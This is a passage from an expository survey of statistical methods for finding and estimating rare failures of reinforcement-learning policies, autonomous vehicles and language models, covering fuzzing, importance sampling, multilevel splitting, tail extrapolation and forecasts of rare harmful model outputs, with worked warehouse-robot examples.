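By this measure, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes in CARLA fell into two groups, the fewest in the whole comparison, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six. G-Model found the most varied crashes in CARLA but some of the least varied in BipedalWalker. Varied starting situations don't guarantee varied crashes. SeqDivFuzz's crashes in BipedalWalker came from eight groups of starting situations, the most of any method, but showed only two kinds of behaviour.

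The result also depends on which behaviour is compared. In Lunar Lander, Mazouni and colleagues found that quality-diversity search produced almost three times as many kinds of failing landing as random testing, but the final states of its failed runs were up to 30% less spread out. They suggest that the craft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

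The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting situations. An engineer who wants to find as many weaknesses as possible can therefore gain more by combining two methods than by running one for longer.

### Starting with the hardest cases

Reward can guide a search only if it falls as the policy gets closer to failing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose PRT, a method that ignores reward and starts where the task looks hardest. For a pole balanced on a cart, it starts with the pole tilted and moving as much as allowed.

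PRT spreads its tests by placing each new one far from the earlier ones. Suppose a starting value can lie between 0 and 1, and the tester has tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 from its neighbours, but 1 is 0.3 from 0.7. PRT therefore tests close to 1 next, and then close to 0.5. This favours the ends of the range, where many control tasks are hardest. In Mountain Car the hardest start is in the middle, so Lin and colleagues rearrange the range to make PRT test there first.

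They counted the tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. Each of the four policies failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests.

| Task | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality-diversity search | G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 | 836 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 | over 96,000 |
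| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 | 4,008 |

In CartPole and Lunar Lander, random testing beat all four of the older guided methods. Every successful CartPole run earns the same reward, so a search can't use reward to find where the policy is close to failing. In Lunar Lander, many successful runs earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. In Mountain Car, low-reward cases surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found one after only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful random runs it received as starting material. If those runs are included, MDPFuzz needed about as many runs as random testing.

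PRT needed at least 58% fewer tests than random testing on every task, but it depends on someone knowing what is hard for the policy. In Mountain Car, the guess about what is hard was slightly wrong, as the failures lay to one side of the middle. In Humanoid, where each test case has 47 numbers, PRT's advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

### Searching with a learned simulator

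When only a few runs are possible, a tester can search using predicted outcomes and run only the cases that seem most likely to fail. Indago learns to predict failure from the policy's training log, but uses only each episode's starting situation and whether the policy failed. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole log to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops step by step, including what the policy will do. The world model can then generate a complete episode from a new starting situation without the simulator.

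At each step t of a predicted episode, the network gives a probability d_t that the episode ends there and a score y_t for how much this ending looks like a failure. The score of the episode is

Σ (probability of reaching step t) × d_t × y_t, summed over all steps t.

Suppose an episode has three steps with failure scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, and that its chances of ending at each step, if it gets that far, are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Its overall chances of ending at each step are then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so its score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. DreamTest averages this score over several predicted episodes and searches for starting situations with a high average.

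Xu and colleagues then ran 50 proposed test cases per method in the real simulator and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The table gives the best result of each kind.

| Task | DreamTest | Other predictors | MDPFuzz or random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| Driving by camera | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

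DreamTest's lead over the other predictors is statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. The predicted episodes don't have to be accurate in detail for their scores to rank the dangerous roads above the safe ones. In some episodes, the car drives on after the point where it would really have crashed.

The comparison with random testing is less clear for driving. When Xu and colleagues reran roads from the training log, the finished policy failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random tests would contain about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one, so its tests probably came from an easier mix of roads.

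The results also depend on which search procedure uses the predictions, and the best procedure differed between tasks. On the driving task, ranking 3,000 random candidates gave the 12.2 new failures. A genetic search with the same predictor found about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. Counting every failure would have made the genetic search look much better than it was.

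### Tests that work for more than one policy

A search usually produces test cases for the policy it was run on. Developers often train many versions of a policy, and repeating the search for each one takes a lot of computation. Betten and colleagues therefore select reusable test cases with the difficulty score described earlier, which rises with the share of policies that fail. They group the cases by the policies' behavior and confidence in their actions, and keep the hardest case in each group.

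To see how well the tests carry over, they ran 20 other strong policies on the selected cases. Solvable failures that MDPFuzz had found with one policy made only 24% of the other policies fail in Breakout, but 88% in Space Invaders. Using 15 policies to select from the same failures raised the failure rate by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. When the search itself used the difficulty score, the failure rate was up to 23 points higher than with single-policy selection. The computation needed for selection grows in proportion to the number of policies, while each added policy increases difficulty by less.

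Choosing only the hardest cases can make a test suite one-sided. In the game Asterix, the 20 policies failed the 2,500 hardest cases 95% of the time, but a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. When Betten and colleagues instead kept one case of each kind, the passes were spread almost evenly across the policies.

### What a search without failures shows

The number of failures a search finds does not measure how often the policy fails. After Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker policy on the crashes that QDFuzz had found, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer crashes. But MDPFuzz found 30.7% more than before, and the failure rate in 1,000 random tests went from 1.6% to 1.9%.

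A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret. Its tests are not independent draws from the operational distribution, so the rule of three doesn't apply. If the warehouse company uses its 1,000 trials for a guided search and sees no collision, it cannot conclude that p is below 0.3%, because the search may have run every trial in aisles where collisions are unlikely.

In Lin and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment, 19 of G-Model's 20 attempts ended after 100,000 tests without a failure. If the tests had been random, each of those 19 attempts would have put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000. The policy actually failed in 56 out of 100,000 random tests, almost 19 times that limit. G-Model tends to concentrate its tests near the edges of the range, and this policy failed nearer the middle, so the 19 attempts did not show that the failure rate was below 3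 in 100,000.

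## How can tests aimed at failures still yield a failure rate?

Tests aimed at failures can still yield a failure rate if the tester draws them from a known distribution. In *importance sampling*, the tester chooses this distribution, called the *proposal distribution*, and gives each failure more or less weight depending on how common its situation is in real use.

### Weighting the failures

Let μ(x) be the probability that an episode in real use starts from situation x, q(x) the probability that the tester draws x, and f(x) the chance that the policy fails from there. Then

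p = Σ μ(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [μ(x) / q(x)] × f(x), summed over all situations x.

The second sum only multiplies and divides by q(x), but this turns it into an average over cases drawn from the proposal. The ratio w(x) = μ(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*, which is unrelated to state importance. The tester runs n cases, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n:

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if case i fails and 0 otherwise.

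The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every situation that occurs in use and from which the policy can fail (Uesato et al.). If the warehouse company ran all its trials at the junction, the estimate would miss any failures in ordinary deliveries.

Suppose instead that the company runs 500 of its 1,000 trials at the junction and 500 on ordinary deliveries. Junction deliveries make up 1% of real use and 50% of the tests, so each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each ordinary delivery has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester can expect about five collisions at the junction and will almost certainly see none elsewhere. The estimate is 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is very close to the true rate.

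The standard error of this estimate is about 62% of p, so the estimate is still rough. With 1,000 random deliveries, the standard error would be more than three times p, and the company would need about 26,000 random deliveries to match the precision of the weighted trials.

### Choosing the proposal

The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, equals

(1/n) × [Σ μ(x)² × f(x) / q(x) − p²].

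The variance of the estimated failure rate is smallest when q(x) is proportional to μ(x) × √f(x). This product is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 for the junction and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for ordinary deliveries, so dividing the trials equally between them is nearly optimal for this robot.

The square root appears because the tester controls the starting situation but not the chance events that follow. If the starting situation determined the outcome, f(x) would always be 0 or 1, and the best proposal would draw only failing cases. Every weight would then equal p, so a single test would give the exact failure rate, but the tester would have to know p to construct the proposal.

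A more obvious choice is to draw situations in proportion to their share of failures, μ(x) × f(x). The junction causes 99% of the collisions, so it would get about 990 of the 1,000 trials. A collision in one of the ten ordinary deliveries would then have a weight of about 101, and the variance would be exactly the same as with random testing.

### An estimate that is too low without any sign of it

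The tester chose the equal split because ordinary deliveries seemed safe. If they actually fail once in 1,000, p is 0.00109 and the estimate is still unbiased, but its possible values are far apart.

| Collisions in the 500 ordinary trials | Probability | Estimate, with five collisions at the junction | Compared with the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.0001 | 11 times too low |
| 1 | 30% | 0.0021 | 1.9 times too high |
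| 2 | 8% | 0.0041 | 3.7 times too high |

In 61% of cases the tester sees no collisions in the ordinary trials, just as if ordinary deliveries were safe. The standard error calculated from those results is about 0.000045, so the true rate is 22 standard errors above the estimate. More trials at the junction would reduce the calculated standard error and make the result even more misleading. The only sign of the problem is in the unweighted results of the ordinary trials. With no collisions in 500 trials, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is 0.6%, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible.

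Finding many failures does not guarantee a good estimate of the failure rate. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that hitting failures more often does not by itself improve on random testing, because the weights can add more variance than the extra failures remove.

An experiment with a text classifier supports this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing 200 test sentences for DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled sentences as positive or negative. On one data set, favouring sentences the model was unsure about found 85 errors on average, compared with 17 for random sampling. Yet random sampling was often among the best methods for estimating accuracy. The method with the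 most accurate estimates on that data set also found only 17 errors, while one that found 70 was among the least accurate. The model mislabelled about 8% of the sentences, so random sampling found enough errors to estimate the rate, but 200 random episodes of a policy that fails once in 10,000 would probably include no failures.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The warehouse robot's tester knew which deliveries were risky, but in most tasks the tester has to find this out. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how to do so by training a *failure predictor*, a model that needs little compute and estimates f(x) from the starting situation.

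After about 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid failed only once in 110,000 episodes. Running the finished policy for another 300,000 episodes would yield about three failures, far too few to train a predictor. They therefore trained the predictor on episodes from the humanoid's training, when weaker versions fell more often. Its inputs were the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise added to the humanoid's actions.

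The failure search drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. Across five humanoid policies, the median number of episodes needed was 33, compared with 110,000 for random testing. This took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, not counting 70 minutes to train the predictor.

To estimate the failure rate, they used the predictor to build a proposal:

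1. Draw a starting situation from the operational distribution, which costs almost nothing.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), using the predicted f(x). Otherwise draw again.
3. Run the policy from each situation kept. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large number of starting situations.

If the predictions for the warehouse robot are correct, a collision at the junction adds 10 to the total and a collision on an ordinary delivery adds 1,000. The average of √f(x) is 0.00199, so five junction collisions in 1,000 runs give an estimated failure rate of 50/1,000 × 0.00199, or about 0.0001, as before. The predictor only has to get the relative risks right, because if every prediction were ten times too high, multiplying by the average of √f(x) would cancel the error.

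Uesato and colleagues then asked how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

| Task | With the failure predictor | Random testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |
| Driving in a simulator | 750 | 11,000 | 14-fold |

For the humanoid, the saving is about a hundred times smaller than in the search for a single failure, because estimating the failure rate requires accounting for every kind of failure in the right proportion.

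The predictor also helped to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the 36 did on average.

This approach assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. If early versions of the warehouse robot collided only at the junction, and a late change in training made it start colliding in ordinary aisles, the predictor would rate those aisles as safe. The tester would seldom run tests there, and the estimate would probably be too low. Uesato and colleagues found that the humanoid's failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so later versions are not always better.

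They acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates the risk of failure in some situations, but they give two reasons why this danger is limited. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overrate the risk, and their humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its data. They also suggest spending half the budget on random tests and using the estimate from those tests if they produce several failures. The tester then never needs more than about twice as many episodes as with random testing alone.

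Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they had also run the humanoid through 20 million random episodes. Testers need a failure predictor only when they can't run that many episodes, and then they can't check their estimates this way.

### Approaching failure in stages

Two older methods work without weaker agents but require a score showing how close each run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues did not use these methods because the only result they had from each run was whether the humanoid had fallen.

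*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If the score is the robot's smallest distance from a person, the collision probability is the chance of coming within 2 metres, times the chance of coming within 0.8 metres given that it came within 2, and so on down to contact. With 1,000 simulated deliveries, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Run 250 random deliveries and keep the 25 that came closest to a person. Suppose all of these came within 2 metres.
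2. Slightly alter the chance events in each of the 25, such as the moment when a worker steps out, and run it again. Use the altered run if it also comes within 2 metres, and otherwise count the old one again. The program must also reject some changes towards unlikely events, so that the runs keep their natural proportions. After ten rounds there are 250 results, all within 2 metres.
3. Keep the closest 25 of these, which might all be within 0.8 metres, and repeat the alterations with that limit.
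4. Do the same once more with a limit of, say, 0.2 metres, and count the collisions among the last 250 results.

If 25 of the final 250 runs are collisions, the estimated failure rate is (25/250)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error would be about 38% of the failure rate if the runs were independent. It is larger in practice because each new set of 250 descends from only 25 runs, so many of its runs are alike. The tester also needs control over the chance events, which is possible in a simulator but not on a warehouse floor.

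The *cross-entropy method* improves a proposal distribution step by step and then uses it for importance sampling. Suppose a single number x describes the wind during a drone's flight. In real use, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the drone crashes if x exceeds 4, which happens about once in 32,000 flights. The tester doesn't know the limit of 4 but can see how close the drone comes to the ground. In each round, the tester draws many values of x from a proposal bell curve, picks the 10% of flights that came closest to crashing, and moves the centre of the proposal to the weighted average of their x values.

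| Round | Centre of the proposal | Worst tenth of flights | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | x above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | all are crashes, so use every crash (x above 4) | 4.23 |

The name comes from the measure of distance between two distributions that this update minimizes. With the centre at 4.23, about 59% of the simulated flights crash. A crash at x = 4 has a weight of about 0.00034, and the weighted average is close to 1 in 32,000.

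Now suppose the drone also crashes if x is below −4, with no near misses in milder wind from that side. The true failure rate is then twice as high, but every round moves the proposal further from values below −4. The final proposal would produce one about once in 10¹⁶ draws. Although the estimate is unbiased in theory, in practice it will be half the true rate. Splitting has the same weakness, because the first selection keeps only runs that came close to one kind of failure.

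Arief, Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). If the proposal is centred on one of two failure regions, the estimate settles on the probability of that region alone, yet the error calculated from the samples still looks acceptable.

They also measured the effect on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, where they could calculate the true failure probabilities, which were as low as 4 in 10²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the method's own error estimate was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but a tester does not normally know how many failure regions there are.

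In a second experiment, a simulated car followed another whose driver accelerated or braked at random. Random testing produced no crash in 10,000 runs. Splitting and the single bell curve gave stable estimates, but a mixture of 64 bell curves gave a higher one. Arief and colleagues conclude that the two lower estimates were too low. Stable results are therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

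### Long episodes and driving tests

If the tester also changes the probabilities of events during a run, such as another driver's decision to brake, the run's weight is the product of one ratio per step. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and each multiplies the weight by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average weight is 1, but the typical weight is less than one millionth, and the average depends on a few rare runs with very large weights. If the sample contains none of those runs, the estimate is far too low, and if it contains one, the estimate can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

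In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) faced this problem at NASA with a simulated aircraft landing in gusty wind. They used adaptive stress testing to find likely paths to failure, then built a proposal distribution around the failures it found. At each step, the program drew the gust either from the normal distribution or from a version shifted towards the failure. This limits the likelihood ratio at each step, but the ratios multiply over a flight. If half of the draws come from the normal distribution, no single ratio can exceed 2, yet the product over 20 steps can reach about a million. They note that the estimate tends to be too low because the samples crowd around the known failure, and they suggest adding a separate upper bound from random tests.

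*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), by the same two researchers, drops importance weights. The method starts from a failing run, repeatedly alters its chance events and accepts or rejects each change, much as splitting does. To estimate the failure probability p, it moves gradually from a distribution over all runs to one over failing runs only. The average distance from failure along the way gives the natural logarithm of p. An error of 1 in the logarithm is a factor of 2.7 in p, so the method can give a usable result for very rare failures. On two simple examples, the estimates were accurate and slightly too high on average, which is safer than too low. The tester needs a simulator that allows control of every chance event, and a measure of the distance from failure.

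In driving tests, researchers have kept the weights but altered fewer steps. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that importance sampling can be severely inefficient in complex traffic scenes because the weights vary so much, so many methods handle only short scenes with few vehicles. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) let the surrounding traffic behave normally most of the time and trained it to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and which one. Steps with normal behaviour have a ratio of 1, so they leave the weight unchanged. In the example above, altering three steps instead of 100 would keep every weight between 0.125 and 3.375.

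Training such traffic is difficult because normal driving is rarely dangerous, so the program learns nothing about crashes from most of the data. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) remove the harmless moments from the training data and connect the critical ones. They tested the method on a real automated car, which reacted to simulated vehicles around it on highway and urban test tracks. They report that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic, without biasing the estimate. At that rate, a test that would otherwise take 300 million miles would take between 3,000 and 300,000 miles.

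"Unbiased" here means correct for the traffic model, which Feng and colleagues built from records of human driving. If the model omits a kind of behaviour that causes crashes, the estimate omits those crashes too. The traffic program must also give some probability to every manoeuvre that could cause a crash. If it has learned to favour sudden lane changes but the car's weakness is a slow vehicle ahead, the estimate will probably be too low, as it was for the drone and the second wind direction.

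### Upper limits from weighted tests

Since weighted estimates tend to be too low when the proposal misses something, some researchers calculate an upper limit instead. Arief and colleagues do this with Deep-PrAE, which assumes that making a failing case more extreme never makes it safe. Suppose the robot avoids a worker who walks at 2 metres a second on a floor with 3 millimetres of water. Under this assumption, it will also avoid any slower worker on any drier floor. Each safe test therefore shows that all milder cases are safe, and the method treats every case not shown to be safe as a possible failure.

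A neural network then learns a simpler outline that still contains all these possible failures. An optimisation program finds the most likely points in different parts of the outline. Importance sampling then uses a bell curve around each point to estimate the outline's probability. This probability is at least p because the outline contains every failure.

On the artificial problem, Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value, even though its first batch of tests came from the cross-entropy run that had missed one of the two regions. For the car-following task, Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 400 seconds of computing, compared with 3.7 months for random testing. The car in that experiment followed a fixed formula rather than a learned policy. The assumption can also fail, as in Mountain Car,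 where the hardest starting positions are near the middle of the range. The method requires inputs that follow bell curves, though Arief and colleagues expect it can be extended to some other distributions.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, need no assumption about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the tests from a distribution aimed at likely failures and the rest from the operational distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), and this makes it possible to calculate a confidence bound for a finite number of tests:

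upper limit = estimate + √(2V × ln(2/β) / n) + 7W × ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

Here V is the variance of the weighted results in the sample, and β is the accepted risk of error, such as 5%. The last term allows for a heavily weighted failure that the sample happens to lack. If the tests are well aimed at failures, V is small, and the gap between the limit and the true rate shrinks almost in proportion to the number of tests. With random testing, halving the gap takes about four times as many tests.

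They tried the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and an accepted risk of one in a million, the upper limit was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from random tests. The true rate was about 0.0137, so the targeted tests removed most of the gap between the limit and the true rate, even though the learned region missed some of the failures. But the drone failed in more than 1% of flights, so random testing was already precise. The limit also holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic, as DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains. A researcher from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, took part in the work.

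The formula gives a loose limit for the warehouse robot. The equal split gives W = 1.98, and after 1,000 trials with five collisions at the junction and none elsewhere, the 95% upper limit is 1.7%. Nearly all of that 1.7% comes from the formula's last term. A thousand random deliveries without a collision would give a limit of 0.3%, although the targeted trials give a much better estimate of p. For this robot, the weighted limit becomes tighter than the limit from random testing only after about two million trials.

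## Can a sample predict failures rarer than any it contains?

If none of the warehouse company's 1,000 deliveries ends in a collision, counting and importance sampling both give an estimated failure rate of zero. But some deliveries came closer to a collision than others, so a tester can record how close each one came, fit a curve to the worst results, and extend it to the point of failure.

As in multilevel splitting, the tester needs a graded score, such as the robot's smallest distance from a person. For a language model, the score might be the probability that a question leads to a harmful answer. The tester can often calculate this probability even if the model never gives that answer during the tests.

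### Extending the tail

Suppose that in 1,000 random deliveries the robot comes within 2 metres of a person 100 times, within 1.6 metres 10 times and within 1.2 metres once. Coming 0.4 metres closer is ten times rarer each time. Contact is three more steps of 0.4 metres away, so if the pattern continues, its probability is a thousand times smaller than 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. The rule of three, applied to the same trials, gives only an upper limit of 0.3%.

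The reason to expect a pattern comes from extreme value theory. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest of many independent draws from one distribution. If this largest value, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution has one of only three forms. A related result describes the tail itself. For a score that rises as failure gets closer, and a high threshold u,

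P(score > u + y, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + ξ × y/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), which gives the constant factor of ten in the example. With a positive ξ the tail thins out more slowly, and with a negative ξ it ends at a maximum score.

The forecast is very sensitive to ξ. All three tails in the table match on how often the robot comes within 2 metres and within 1.6 metres.

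| Shape ξ | Expected deliveries within 1.2 m, out of 1,000 | Probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.1 | Zero (never closer than 0.9 m) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.2 | 2 | about 1 in 9,300 |

A thousand deliveries are not enough to tell whether the expected count is one or two, but the resulting failure rates differ by a factor of about 100.

The result also requires that the tests be independent draws from the operational distribution, that the tail be regular enough to have a limit, and that the threshold be high enough for the approximation to hold. The theorem does not specify how high that is. Some testers avoid estimating ξ by assuming that it is zero and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the frequencies. The straight line is a further assumption, since the bell curve has a limiting ξ of zero and the logarithm of its tail still bends downwards however far out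 the tester looks.

### Near misses on the road

Traffic engineers use the same reasoning to estimate crash rates from near misses. One of their scores is the time to collision, the time left until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed or direction. The choice of score matters because a car that passes a parked lorry with half a metre to spare may be in no danger, so a tail fitted to distances would mix routine manoeuvres with narrow escapes.

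The forecast also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes late, because it will have many near misses for every collision. But if a car's camera fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the car doesn't brake at all, and its earlier driving may have been normal. Near misses from late braking can't be used to estimate how often the camera fails.

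### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs. They fed random text to three small language models and estimated how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top choice to come next. Each method had only 65,536 runs. To check the estimates, they used about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of text to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

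One of their methods can estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample. It splits the network's internal state on each run into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs the first part from each run with the second part from every run. Suppose the warehouse robot collides only if the floor is wet and a worker is running. The 1,000 deliveries include ten with a wet floor and ten with a running worker, but none with both. Pairing the floor conditions from each delivery with the workers' behavior from every delivery gives a million imaginary deliveries, 100 of which have both, so the estimated probability of a collision is 1 in 10,000. This estimate is too high if workers avoid running on wet floors, since the two conditions are then not independent.

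In the experiments, importance sampling gave better estimates than this method, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw a use for methods that do not search for failing inputs, because in some systems these inputs are practically impossible to find but their frequency is easy to estimate.

Before comparing the methods' errors, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not know. They did this because importance sampling often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned zero, and their measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) set out to correct this weakness.

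Parulekar and Liu replaced the measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates. They also applied multilevel splitting to the network's internal states. With roughly equal penalties, their method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and almost tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

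### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied tail extrapolation to commercial models. For each query they measured the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

One method is to take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score. Extending the line predicts the score that one query in n will exceed, where n is much larger than the number of queries in the evaluation set.

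As an invented example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4, which raises ψ by 0.69. If each further factor of ten does the same, one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and never saw a harmful answer could then predict that 100,000 users' queries will probably include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in ten attempts.

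For the main experiment, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results on larger sets. The alternative method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

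| Forecast quantity | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the rest must have missed by a wide margin. The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%.

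The third quantity, the chance of at least one harmful answer, can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, it is 63%.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the network. That probability is only a proxy, because a model can give the same information in many other words, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. A robot tester who wanted failure probabilities instead of distances would also have to repeat runs from each starting situation. With 1,000 trials, the warehouse company could run ten starting situations 100 times each, but that would give only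 ten values, hardly enough to fit a tail.

The larger sets were at most about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, and both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens if users' queries differ from the evaluation queries or if attackers adapt to the model.

### Usually too high, sometimes far too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that these forecasts tend to be too high even if the tail is perfectly straight. Random scatter in the ten highest scores tends to make the fitted line too flat, so it reaches a given rarity at too high a score. The error grows as the line is extended further. If the warehouse robot's distances followed the straight line exactly, its closest approach in 100,000 deliveries would average about 0.30 metres, but forecasts of it from the ten closest of 1,000 deliveries would average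 about 0.03 metres.

A tail that is not straight adds further error. If it thins out faster than the line, the forecast is even higher, and if it thins out more slowly, the forecast is lower and may be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 real chatbot conversations to 50,000, using five scores such as the length and toxicity of the answers. Four of the five forecasts were too high on average, apparently because several of the scores approach an upper limit that the smaller sample doesn't reach.

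The dangerous error occurs when the sample misses a rare kind of situation with a high risk of failure. If such situations make up a share ε of all cases, the chance that m tests contain none of them but N later cases contain at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

The warehouse robot can have this problem. Suppose the distances in ordinary deliveries follow the line fitted earlier, so that one in a million of these deliveries ends in a collision. At the junction, in 1 crossing out of 100, a worker steps out from behind a shelf too late for the robot to stop. In the other 99, the robot keeps its usual distance. Collisions at the junction then occur in 1 delivery out of 10,000, without any increase in near misses.

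With ε = 0.0001, 1,000 tests and 100,000 later deliveries, the formula gives 90%. In those cases the tester sees 100, 10 and 1 near misses at the three distances, which fit perfectly, and predicts 0.1 collisions in the next 100,000 deliveries, when the true average is about ten. The tests include about ten trips through the junction, but these trips look like all the others. Even 10,000 tests would have a 37% chance of missing the problem. The rule of three's limit of 0.3% is much looser than the forecast, but it is still correct here because it doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

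### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. At each training step, the program randomly splits a pool of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fits the line to the small set and compares its forecasts with the worst scores in the large one. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

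Σ wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²,

summed over the ranks beyond the evaluation set, where the wⱼ set how much each rank counts. A model could satisfy this by failing more often in a predictable way, so the program ignores any contribution that would make a task's risk higher. A second term in the training objective protects the model's ordinary performance.

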